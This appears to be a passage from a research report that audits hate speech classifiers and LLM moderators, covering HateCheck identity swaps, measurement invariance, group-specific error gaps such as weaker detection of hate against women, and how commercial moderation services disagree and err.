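A platform might reasonably decide to flag every slur because it can't know who is speaking. The American think tank AEI asks how any moderator, human or algorithmic, could always determine a speaker's intent, as Meta's exception requires. Anyone can claim to belong to the group a slur targets. Even a sincere speaker may hurt some readers by using a slur. This concern came up when the Oversight Board consulted organisations about reclaimed Arabic words.

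The argument is stronger if a missed attack does more damage than a wrongful removal. A platform that considers it four times as bad should flag any post with more than a 20 percent chance of being harmful, since at 20 percent the expected damage from leaving the post up equals that from removing it (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). In Dorn and colleagues' data, 15.5 percent of the sentences were harmful when written by in-group authors and 82.4 percent when written by outsiders. If nine in ten authors were in-group, about 22 percent of such posts would be harmful, and the platform would flag them all despite knowing that most were fine.

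But the two harms fall on different people, and wrongful removals mostly affect the group that the rule is supposed to protect. In its 2022 decision on Arabic words, the Oversight Board called over-moderation of persecuted minorities "a serious and widespread threat to their freedom of expression", and it has since repeated the passage. A platform that gives this harm proper weight might not accept the four-to-one ratio.

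The calculation also treats the posts as indistinguishable, but many can be told apart. The case that AEI discusses began when a drag performer described themselves in a caption with a form of the f-slur. Meta acknowledges in *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) that removing the post was a mistake. The caption could have been a lie, but self-description is useful evidence. In IYKYK, one of the best predictors of whether annotators wanted a post reported was whether the slur was aimed at its writer. Flagging every slur ignores that evidence, and it doesn't catch hateful messages without slurs, which were most of what AutoMod missed.

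Flagging every slur would enforce a total ban, but it breaks the rules of Meta and Twitch, which promise exceptions. The list of slurs also needs checking, because meanings change. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) recommends that Meta publish how it audits its lists for each market, including the criteria for removing words.

A platform can flag a post without removing it. Chance and Chang suggest sending cases that depend on who is speaking to human reviewers, and Meta now lets users add context when they appeal. The added context may help more than human review does. When members of the affected communities judged the same posts from the text alone, they often disagreed about which ones to report, even after being told what to assume about the author.

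## When the same sentence is judged differently for different groups

A classifier may miss more hate against women than against Muslims because the posts about women are harder to judge. An identity swap rules out this explanation by changing only the group named in a sentence. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. They proposed measuring how much a classifier's score changes, on average, across all the swaps of a sentence.

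### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a public set of test sentences that includes thousands of such swaps. They borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where testers separately check each thing a program should do. After reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, they settled on 29 tests. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, such as threats, dehumanizing claims and hate with deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain acceptable sentences that look similar, such as "No [group] deserves to die."

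Most of the sentences come from templates, which the researchers filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the template that produced the sentence. That left 3,728 sentences, including those from 421 templates that cover all seven groups. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are acceptable.

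Röttger and colleagues tested four systems around the end of 2020. Two were BERT classifiers, trained on the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had examined for dialect bias. The others were Perspective and a commercial filter called SiftNinja. This is the percentage of the 421 sentences about each group that each system judged correctly:

| Group | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
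|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

The first classifier got 147 sentences about women right. Even if all 147 were hateful, it would still have missed 178 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 55 percent. The second classifier has the same architecture but did worst on sentences about disabled people, so the weaknesses probably come from the training data.

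A system can treat groups equally while taking little account of what a sentence says. Perspective's accuracy is similar across groups, but it is only slightly above the 77 percent that a program flagging everything would score for each group. It correctly classified only 3.8 percent of sentences of the type "No [group] deserves to die." SiftNinja is about as even across groups, and it missed 91 percent of all the hateful sentences in HateCheck.

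### One standard for every group

Social scientists have studied this kind of failure for decades, mostly in questionnaires and exams. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied their vocabulary to computer systems. Social scientists use the term "construct" for something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and that researchers infer from things they can observe, such as income. Hatefulness is also a construct, and a classifier is an instrument for measuring it.

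An instrument's errors can depend on the group it measures. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of self-reported height on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do it more often and by more, so the reports overstate the difference between the sexes, and collecting more of them wouldn't correct this.

An instrument that applies one standard to every group has measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper about using human tests on AI systems, gives the formal definition that the statistician William Meredith published in 1993:

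$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here *X* is the score, *ξ* (xi) is the true level of the construct, *g* is the group and *F* is the distribution of scores. For hate speech, the formula means that two equally hateful posts should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group each one attacks.

Suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of hateful posts about Muslims and 90 percent of those about women. If there are 1,000 of each, a researcher who counts the flags will report 990 and 900, and conclude that Muslims receive 10 percent more hate, a difference created by the classifier. An identity swap can detect the problem, assuming the sentence is equally hateful about both groups.

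### Four current models on matched sentences

On 24 and 25 September 2026, Wang and Song ran this test for *Same Sentence, Different Construct* on four LLM classifiers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The prompt asked for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, but didn't define hate speech. The models' balanced accuracy on all of HateCheck was between 0.953 and 0.966, which most researchers would accept as good enough to use.

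To look for differences between groups, Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error. For each template, they took the model's error on one group (1 if it was wrong, 0 if it was right) and subtracted its average error on the other groups. Then they averaged over the templates:

$$\text{excess}_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(m_{g,t} - \bar{m}_{\text{others},t}\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of templates, *m* is the error on group *g*'s version of template *t*, and the *m* with a bar is the average error on the other groups' versions. Here is an invented example with four hateful templates and three groups, where 1 means that the model missed the sentence:

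| Template | Women | Muslims | Trans people | Excess for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The average for women is 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375, an excess of 37.5 percentage points. Template D adds nothing because the model misses it for every group, which suggests the sentence is hard rather than that the model is unfair. The same calculation gives 0 for Muslims and −37.5 points for trans people. The excesses always add up to zero, so they show only how a group fares relative to the others.

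The results for the 325 hateful templates are below. A template counts as a "reversal" if the model flagged the versions about some groups and passed the versions about others. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Templates with a reversal | Of these, version about women missed | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 34 (10.5%) | 30 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
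| DeepSeek | 20 (6.2%) | 16 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM | 7 (2.2%) | 6 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax | 3 (0.9%) | 2 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

When a model treated the groups differently, women were nearly always among those it protected less well. Hy4 missed 9 or 10 percent of the hateful sentences about women, but an average of only 1 or 2 percent when the same sentences were about other groups. Immigrants were the only other group with a clear excess, with Hy4 missing hateful sentences about them 2.9 percentage points more often.

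Hy4's misses included plain statements such as "Women are just so sickening." Nine of its 32 misses on women were sentences with deliberate misspellings, and when Hy4 missed a sentence, it tended to miss the misspelled version too. The 95 percent intervals treat templates as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

The gap between groups is far smaller now than it was in the worst BERT classifier. MiniMax hardly has one, and Perspective didn't have one even in 2020, so developers can evidently avoid it, whether or not they were trying to. Wang and Song therefore go too far when they argue that the weakness must be structural because it was found in classifiers from 2021 and again in modern LLMs.

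### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song also compared the reasons that a model gave for different versions of the same template. Some examples, partly paraphrased:

| Model | Template | Why it passed the version about women | Why it flagged the version about trans people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | "I really can't stand [group] like you." | "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender" | Strong aversion to transgender people as a group |
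| DeepSeek | "I have so much disdain for these [group]." | Personal disdain, with no protected characteristic as the target | Strong disdain for transgender people as a group |
| GLM | "I really am just going to murder that [person]." | Exaggerated frustration with one individual | Explicit threat of violence against a trans person |

Hy4's first reason mentions gender but still treats the remark as personal. To see how common this was, Wang and Song searched the models' reasons for phrases that deny a group is the target or describe the hostility as personal. For the missed sentences about women, 73 percent of Hy4's reasons contained such a phrase, as did 67 percent of GLM's and 56 percent of DeepSeek's. When the same models flagged the same templates for other groups, at most 7 percent of their reasons contained such a phrase, and 69 to 85 percent mentioned protected status. In 22 of Hy4's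 30 templates, Hy4 used such a phrase to explain why it passed the version about women, but cited protected status when it flagged at least one other version.

Much of this contrast is unavoidable. Once a model has labelled a sentence "non-hateful", its explanation has to fit that label. "This isn't about a group" is an obvious fit, and it would be odd next to the label "hateful". The comparison is more informative about which justification the model gives. For immigrants, Hy4 sometimes gave a different one, calling a claim that more immigrants in government would ruin the country legitimate political commentary.

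The keyword search also has a flaw. As Wang and Song describe it, the pattern for personalising includes hostility "toward a woman" but mentions none of the other six groups. This could inflate the figures for women, though it doesn't affect the quoted examples. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict, so these comparisons suggest explanations for the gap but can't confirm them.

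One explanation is that "that woman" is the ordinary English way to refer to a female stranger, while "that trans person" draws attention to a trait the speaker could have left out. Someone who threatens to murder "that woman" may hate her for reasons unrelated to her sex. HateCheck's definition covers abuse of individuals only if they are attacked for belonging to the group, so a careful human might also hesitate to label this threat hateful, even though the annotators accepted that label.

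This can't explain "Women are just so sickening," which attacks women in general. HateCheck marks whether each hateful sentence targets a group or an individual, so anyone with the models' verdicts could calculate the excess separately for each kind. If the excess disappeared for sentences about women in general, it would mostly reflect how people use the word "woman". If it remained, the models would be applying a laxer standard to hatred of women.

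### Adding a definition to the prompt

The models may have lacked the information that sex is a protected characteristic. Wang and Song tested this by adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as one, to the prompt and rerunning all 2,947 matched sentences.

| Model and group | Excess misses without the definition | With the definition | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.5) |
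| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.5) |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 | +3.8 (1.8 to 6.1) |

The definition didn't close the gap for women, though it may have narrowed it. DeepSeek's misses fell from 16 to 9 and GLM's excess fell from 1.6 to 1.5 points, but neither change is statistically significant. The reasons given for most of the remaining misses were similar to those given before. DeepSeek still passed the threat to murder "that woman", now on the ground that it didn't target her for being a woman, but flagged the same threat for all six other groups.

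The definition made detection worse for hate speech against immigrants. It lists "national or ethnic origin" but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 sentences it had caught before because, according to its stated reasons, immigrants weren't on the list. HateCheck counts immigrants under national origin. A literal reader could disagree, and a platform that wants to protect immigrants should say so in its policy.

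Wang and Song conclude that models follow what a definition leaves out but resist what it includes. One omission and one model are weak evidence for this. The definition may instead have failed to address the models' stated objection, which was usually that the hostility was personal and rarely that sex is unprotected. The definition even supports that objection, because it requires that people be attacked for belonging to a group. A better test would add a sentence to the definition such as "Hostility towards 'women like you' counts as hostility towards women."

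### When the test sentences cause the gap

Rates of wrongly flagged sentences also need careful interpretation. GLM flagged 10.4 percent of the acceptable sentences about Black people in HateCheck, and no more than 3.6 percent for any other group, which looks like a strong bias against mentions of Black people.

But HateCheck doesn't use the same sentences for every group. It includes reclaimed slurs, which are hard for every system, only for some groups, so those groups can have more false positives even when a model judges shared sentences the same way. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs. On the 96 acceptable templates that all seven groups share, GLM's excess for Black people was 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8), a difference of a few sentences.

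The matched comparison shows that most of the gap comes from how the model handles slurs rather than from the word "Black", so changing how the model treats that word would do little to narrow the gap. Black users who reclaim a slur still lose their posts, for the reasons covered earlier.

Many reported gaps between groups have not been tested by changing only the group named in a text. According to *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which tests hate speech detectors on text generated by LLMs, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 acceptable ones, including one that begins "Gay people are awesome". The total of 508 depends partly on how many friendly texts about gay people the dataset contains. Replacing "gay" with another group in the same texts would show how much the word itself contributes to the errors.

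A system can also fail in the same way for every group. MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy of the four systems, but an audit that measured only fairness between groups would rank it first. It had the smallest gap for women, and it wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it, with these errors spread evenly across the groups. The reasons it gave often described the hateful words as a quotation.

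### Mistakes that all four models made

Wang and Song found 26 sentences that all four models got wrong, about 9.5 times as many as the 2.7 expected if the models made their mistakes independently. They calculated the expected number for each of HateCheck's tests and added up the results. For example, if four models each wrongly flagged 40 percent of a set of 65 sentences, independent errors would coincide on 0.4⁴ × 65, or one or two sentences.

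The ratio alone is weak evidence, since some sentences are harder than others and models trained on similar text will get the same ones wrong. The content of the sentences is more informative. Of the 26, 24 abuse individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these acceptable because they don't attack a protected group, but the models called them hate speech.

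OpenAI's moderation categories make this distinction between harassment and hate, but the basic prompt didn't include it, so calling these verdicts errors is a little harsh. The models applied a broader, everyday meaning of "hate speech" than the benchmark did. We don't know whether HateCheck's definition would correct the verdicts, because Wang and Song added it only for the matched templates, which don't include this kind of abuse.

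These verdicts also cast doubt on the reasons the models gave for passing attacks on women. Another sentence that all four flagged, "She should be killed," mentions no group. Yet DeepSeek and GLM passed the threat to murder "that woman" on the grounds that it was aimed at an individual. By that rule, they should have passed both sentences. They don't apply the rule consistently, so it can't fully explain the gap.

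### Other sentences, other models

HateCheck's sentences are made from templates, and results on artificial sentences can be a poor guide to results on real posts. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022 and tested several public classifiers on them. Average precision, which measures how well a system ranks hateful posts above the rest, was 87.2 percent on HateCheck and 9.4 percent on the tweets.

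The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of posts that are hateful, and that share is 69 percent in the English HateCheck but 0.7 percent in the tweets. Still, no system had both precision and recall above 50 percent in any language or country. The classifiers often confused merely offensive tweets with hateful ones, much as the four newer models confused personal abuse with hate speech.

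Wording affects measured gaps too. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded five templates from a later version of Dixon and colleagues' toxicity test in 43 ways that kept the meaning. For the same classifier, the disparity in false negatives between groups rose by 127 percent, while the disparity in false positives fell by 25 percent. An average over HateCheck's 325 hateful templates is much less sensitive to rewording than one over five, but the 8.3-point figure still depends on the particular mix of sentences. More templates with "women like you" would probably raise it.

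HateCheck may also miss the sentences that matter most, because it has no hate specific to one group, such as misogynistic tropes. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves these out because each template has to make sense for all seven groups. They also warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. So a small gap on HateCheck, like MiniMax's, doesn't mean that a model recognises misogyny as people write it.

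HateCheck has also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on it, which could well inflate their accuracy. This is less likely to have created the gap between groups, because the published file gives every version of a template the same label. A model that had memorised the file would also get the sentences about women right, so if anything, memorisation probably makes the gap look smaller.

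All four models come from Chinese companies, and Wang and Song tested them only in English. The evidence on Western models points the same way but is weaker. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024) ran HateCheck on GPT-3.5 in the autumn of 2023 and reported a figure of 47.6 percent for women, against 14.2 percent or less for each other group. They call these error rates, but the seven figures add up to about 100, so they are almost certainly each group's share of the attacks that GPT-3.5 missed. The figures fit a total of 63 misses, 30 of them attacks on women, who are one of the seven groups.

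*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from the Chinese Qwen 3 family, on posts about ten groups. Averaged over the models, AUC was lowest for posts about women, at 0.57, and highest for posts about LGBTQ+ people, at 0.69. It was about 0.65 for men, and the scores for Black people, Muslims and white people were all within 0.02 of the score for women. The posts weren't matched across groups, so those about women may have been harder to judge.

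The comparison with men is useful because HateCheck has no sentences about men, so Wang and Song can't tell whether models under-protect women in particular or discount any hostility based on sex. A study of when models refuse to write harmful text, which is a different task from recognising it, suggests that the second possibility is worth testing. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B to write harmful text about 41 groups, using the same 800 requests for each. Among the five gender groups, the models complied most often when the target was men or women. Gemini and Llama complied least often when the target was trans men or trans women, while GPT-4o's differences by gender were not statistically significant.

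### Should the verdict always be the same?

A reversal, which this report has so far counted as a mistake, can be correct when a sentence is more insulting to one group than to another. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a system that gives both the same score is wrong about at least one. They call such pairs asymmetric and warn that requiring equal verdicts on them can harm the more vulnerable group.

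In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. They argue that calling a Muslim person a terrorist can do more harm than calling a girl one, because it draws on a stereotype that already hurts Muslims. Platforms often have to decide how urgently to handle a post as well as whether to remove it, so the degree of harm matters even when both remarks break the rules.

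A platform might reject that view and prefer a rule that ignores stereotypes, because such a rule is easier to apply and leaves moderators less room for their own politics. Wang and colleagues accept that such judgements are contestable, and ask test builders to state the values behind their tests. Meta's policy treats claims of mental illness differently for religion and for sexual orientation, so an auditor who expected equal verdicts on those claims would be testing a rule that Meta doesn't have.

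A classifier can score the same sentence differently for different groups and still satisfy measurement invariance. Meredith's definition requires equal scores only when two posts are equally hateful. If "terrorist" is more hateful when said of Muslims, an invariant classifier should give it a higher score in that case. Swapping the group named in a sentence keeps the other words fixed, but a test that expects equal scores also assumes that the sentence stays equally hateful.

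Garg and colleagues dealt with this by focusing on non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs. That is a sensible way to find false alarms, but an audit limited to those comments would have missed the gap for women, which consists of hateful sentences that went unflagged. HateCheck avoids the problem by putting the hatred in the rest of the sentence. "[Group] are scum" doesn't rely on a stereotype, so under a policy that protects all seven groups, there is no reason to flag it for only six of them.

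If a developer replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder before the classifier reads a post, swapping one listed term for another can't change the score. Garg and colleagues tested this approach, which they call blindness. Its drawback is that the classifier can't distinguish "That's so gay" from "That's so straight", or apply any rule that depends on which group a post is about.

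## Why different systems judge the same post differently

Audits that swap the group named in a sentence test one system at a time. Auditors can also give the same sentence to several systems, which tests whether a platform's choice of supplier affects what its users may say. Fasching and Lelkes did this with seven systems from 2024 and early 2025: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective. They gave the general models no definition of hate speech, to see what each would treat as hateful by default.

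### Sentences built from parts

They assembled each hateful sentence from four parts and used every possible combination, which statisticians call a full factorial design. The parts were:

- "All" or "Some".
- One of 125 groups, including women, Muslims, college students, Nazis and groups named by a slur.
- A hostile phrase, such as "are criminals" or "are too sensitive".
- No ending, or one of 70 endings. Of these, 25 hint at hostility ("and we need to act now before it's too late"), 25 urge harm ("and they need to be exterminated") and 20 are calls to action ("Let's burn their building down").

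That makes 2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500 sentences. (The paper mentions 55 hostile phrases, which would give 976,250, but its reported total and its figure of 7,668 sentences per group both require 54.) Another 318,750 sentences are positive and 60,000 are neutral.

Every group appears with the same 7,668 combinations of the other parts, so comparing two groups' average scores is equivalent to swapping one group for the other 7,668 times and averaging the differences. An auditor can also compare the average scores for each type of ending to see how much incitement adds to the score.

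Pairing every phrase with every group produces unrealistic sentences like "All single parents are diluting our heritage." It also makes incitement the norm, with 63 percent of sentences urging harm or ending with a call to action. Only one sentence in 71 has no added ending, so the averages are of little use for understanding how systems judge plain insults.

### Average scores

These are the average scores for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1:

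| System | All groups | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.797 | 0.739 | not given |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.583 to 0.714 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.583 to 0.714 | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.583 to 0.714 | 0.417 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.514 | 0.508 | 0.588 |

The gap between the highest and lowest system averages is 0.526 for "woke people" and 0.382 for "Christians". OpenAI's endpoint has the lowest average for "woke people" and the second-highest for "Christians". Its policy could explain this, because OpenAI's hate category covers religion but doesn't list political views. The endpoint may also just use more of the scale, as its scores were the most spread out overall. All six systems with both figures gave higher scores to hostility towards Christians,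 so using more of the scale would widen OpenAI's gap between the two groups even if it ranked every sentence as the others did.

In the study, 98 of the 125 groups had a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) above 0.2 across the seven systems. This probably overstates how much the systems disagree. For "woke people", one of the study's examples of dramatic variation, the seven averages in the table have a standard deviation of only about 0.18. The published figures therefore seem to pool the scores of individual sentences. If so, they include the difference between mild and severe sentences, which would produce some spread even if all seven systems scored every sentence identically.

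Fasching and Lelkes also found more spread for groups defined by interests (0.311), such as animal rights activists, than for groups defined by sexual orientation (0.194). Part of the difference arises because scores for sexual orientation averaged 0.822, and scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary. If the average is *m*, the standard deviation can't exceed √(*m*(1 − *m*)), which is 0.38 for sexual orientation and 0.50 for interest groups. The observed spreads are 51 and 62 percent of those limits, a much smaller difference.

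### Why the scores are hard to compare

A score of 0.95 from one system and 0.57 from another need not conflict. The moderation endpoints return a confidence score for whether a text belongs to a category, while the general models rated severity, using a prompt that defined 1 as no hate speech, 5 as moderate and 10 as extreme. "Some women are too sensitive" could get a high confidence score as hate speech and still get a severity rating of 3.

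Perspective's score measures toxicity, which Fasching and Lelkes treated as hate speech. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that the score doesn't correspond to how common or severe toxicity is, or to how many annotators would agree. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, which is true of hardly any real comment section.

Models can also differ in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured an average mismatch of 0.13 for guard models and 0.205 for general models.

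A good system should spread out its scores, because the test sentences range from "Some college students are too sensitive" to demands for extermination. A system that gave every sentence 0.95 would be perfectly uniform but could not separate mild sentences from severe ones. The spread of scores therefore doesn't show on its own which system is more consistent. OpenAI's endpoint had the largest standard deviation, 0.369, which Fasching and Lelkes interpret as less consistent decision-making. Mistral's endpoint was much more uniform, with the middle half of its scores within 0.014 of each other.

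The factorial design could settle this by showing whether each system scores strong incitement higher than weak incitement. The two researchers are now studying the effect of incitement and comparing the systems' judgements with those of humans, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

### The score at which a system flags

Most of the systems also returned a yes-or-no flag, so Fasching and Lelkes could estimate the score at which each one starts to flag. They fitted a logistic curve to the scores and flags for each group:

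$$P(\text{flag}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs)}}$$

Here *s* is the score, and *a* and *b* are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The estimated cut-off, −*a*/*b*, is the score at which the system is equally likely to flag a sentence or not. If *a* is −6 and *b* is 12, the cut-off is 0.5, and the system flags about 23 percent of sentences that score 0.4 and 77 percent of those that score 0.6.

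For the two endpoints the curve is practically a vertical step. OpenAI's starts flagging at about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629, whatever the group.

Comparing verdicts at these cut-offs is fairer than comparing raw scores, because a flag means much the same thing in both systems. If Mistral's endpoint had passed more than about 15 percent of the hateful sentences, its average score would have been below 0.943 even if all the others had scored 1. It must therefore have flagged at least 84 percent. The middle half of OpenAI's scores spans 0.747, and since no score exceeds 1, the bottom quarter must be at or below 0.253. OpenAI's endpoint therefore passed at least 25 percent. So the two endpoints must have given opposite verdicts on at least 9 percent of the hateful sentences, and probably many more.

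The general models' cut-offs varied by group. Mistral Large's cut-off was about 0.4 for "Christians" and "woke people", 0.5 for "Asians" and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had cut-offs near zero for some slurs. Fasching and Lelkes see this variation as a sign of possible bias, but there are three reasons to be cautious about that interpretation.

The ratings are coarse, with neighbouring ratings about 0.11 apart on the 0-to-1 scale, so Mistral Large's three cut-offs are only about one rating point apart. Mistral Large also often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its cut-offs for the groups those slurs target are based only on the sentences it did score.

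The prompt also asked for the verdict before the number, so a general model that answers "T,8" generated its verdict first and can't have compared the rating with a threshold. The curve describes how the verdict and rating usually go together, not a rule the model applies.

Finally, a cut-off is hard to estimate when a model flags nearly everything. Claude's average score for the most severe anti-Black slur was 1.0, the maximum, so virtually every sentence with that slur had the same score and presumably got the same verdict. Any cut-off below 1 fits the data equally well. The near-zero estimate of Claude's cut-off shows that it flagged these sentences, but not that it would have flagged one with a low score.

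A uniform cut-off doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose an endpoint with a cut-off of 0.40 gives an insult 0.45 when it targets Muslims and 0.35 when it targets women. It flags only the first. Fasching and Lelkes make this point about the two endpoints, where any bias would be in the scores. Conversely, if a general model gives one group lower scores but also has a lower cut-off for it, the two differences may cancel out. The share of sentences flagged for each group would show the net effect, but the study reports average scores and cut-offs instead.

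### When a system flags praise

The positive sentences, such as "All [group] are great people", make it easier to see what each system reacts to. Without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. For some groups the systems gave nearly opposite scores:

| Positive sentences about | Higher average | Lower average |
|---|---|---|
| KKK members | Mistral endpoint, above 0.99 | OpenAI endpoint, 0.03 |
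| White nationalists | Mistral endpoint, above 0.99 | OpenAI endpoint, 0.02 |
| "Alt-right members" | Mistral endpoint, 0.957 | GPT-4o, 0.000 |
| Black people, named by a slur | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.855 to 0.998 | OpenAI endpoint, 0.018 to 0.142 |

A difference of scale can't plausibly explain gaps this large. Mistral's endpoint gives the same praise a low score for most other groups, so the group's name must be raising the score. Perspective behaves similarly, giving praise of "stupid people" an average score of 0.596. OpenAI's endpoint seems to score sentences by their sentiment, even when they contain a slur.

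Fasching and Lelkes count high scores for praise of KKK members as false positives, but many platforms would want to catch such praise. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares the definitions behind four hate speech datasets, and one definition explicitly treats support for hateful entities as hate. Under that definition, Mistral's endpoint is right about this praise and OpenAI's is wrong.

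The slur sentences raise the same problem. "All [slur] are great people" applies a slur to a whole group, and nothing in it suggests that the speaker belongs to the group or is quoting anyone. A policy that allows slurs only when people reclaim or quote them would prohibit this sentence. Under that policy, Claude's high scores are correct, but they don't show whether Claude would recognise when a slur is being reclaimed.

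### Five commercial services

Template sentences can show that systems disagree, but labelled posts are needed to estimate how often each one is wrong. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, between March and August 2024. (This was before OpenAI released Omni-Moderation.) Two of their four datasets, ToxiGen and SBIC, consist largely of implicit hate. Civil Comments and HateXplain are more explicit. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the false-negative rate, in percent:

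| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7 / 52 | 13 / 25 | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 |
| Google | 39 / 36 | 50 / 22 | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 |
| Microsoft | 16 / 64 | 32 / 42 | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 |
| OpenAI | 6 / 33 | 9 / 53 | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 |
| Perspective | 1 / 75 | 22 / 55 | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 |

The 33 percent figure for OpenAI's system on ToxiGen is doubtful. If half the texts were hateful, as the paper reports, the published accuracy of 70.3 percent implies that the system missed about 54 percent of the hateful ones.

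Moderation services make different errors. On the Civil Comments dataset, Google's service wrongly flagged 58 percent of acceptable comments, compared with 3 percent for Perspective, but Perspective missed far more of the hateful ones. Perspective had an advantage on this dataset because its developer, Jigsaw, published it.

Each of the five services wrongly flagged at least 41 percent of the acceptable posts in HateXplain. Because they all did badly, the test itself may be part of the problem. Hartmann and colleagues matched each service's categories to the dataset and used the highest score among the matching categories, so correctly detecting an insult may have been counted as a false positive.

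AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it helps to separate errors caused by a badly set threshold from errors caused by poor ranking. Perspective missed 75 percent of the hateful texts in ToxiGen but had an AUC of 0.829. It ranked the texts fairly well, so a lower threshold would catch many more of the hateful ones. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 0.522, barely better than guessing, so changing the threshold can't fix the problem.

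Hartmann and colleagues also replaced terms for majority groups with terms for minorities, using 34 pairs of words. Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised the scores of acceptable sentences in every service. Amazon's scores rose most with terms for Muslims and Jews, while OpenAI's service was the least affected overall. Terms for Latino people often got lower scores than "white" did.

Swapping identity terms didn't reproduce every failure. Google's service ranked texts about Muslims poorly, but the identity terms themselves had little effect on its scores. Related words such as "Islam" may have caused the poor ranking.

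The researchers then read 928 of the false positives, using SHAP scores to help judge the cause of each error. They attributed 27 percent of Microsoft's false positives to an identity term in an otherwise neutral sentence, but only 6 percent of Perspective's. Google's largest category was plain descriptive statements, at 35 percent. They also thought that 13 percent of Perspective's false positives were actually hateful. Services with similar error rates can therefore misjudge quite different posts, and some of their apparent errors are mistakes in the labels.

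### Models from 2026

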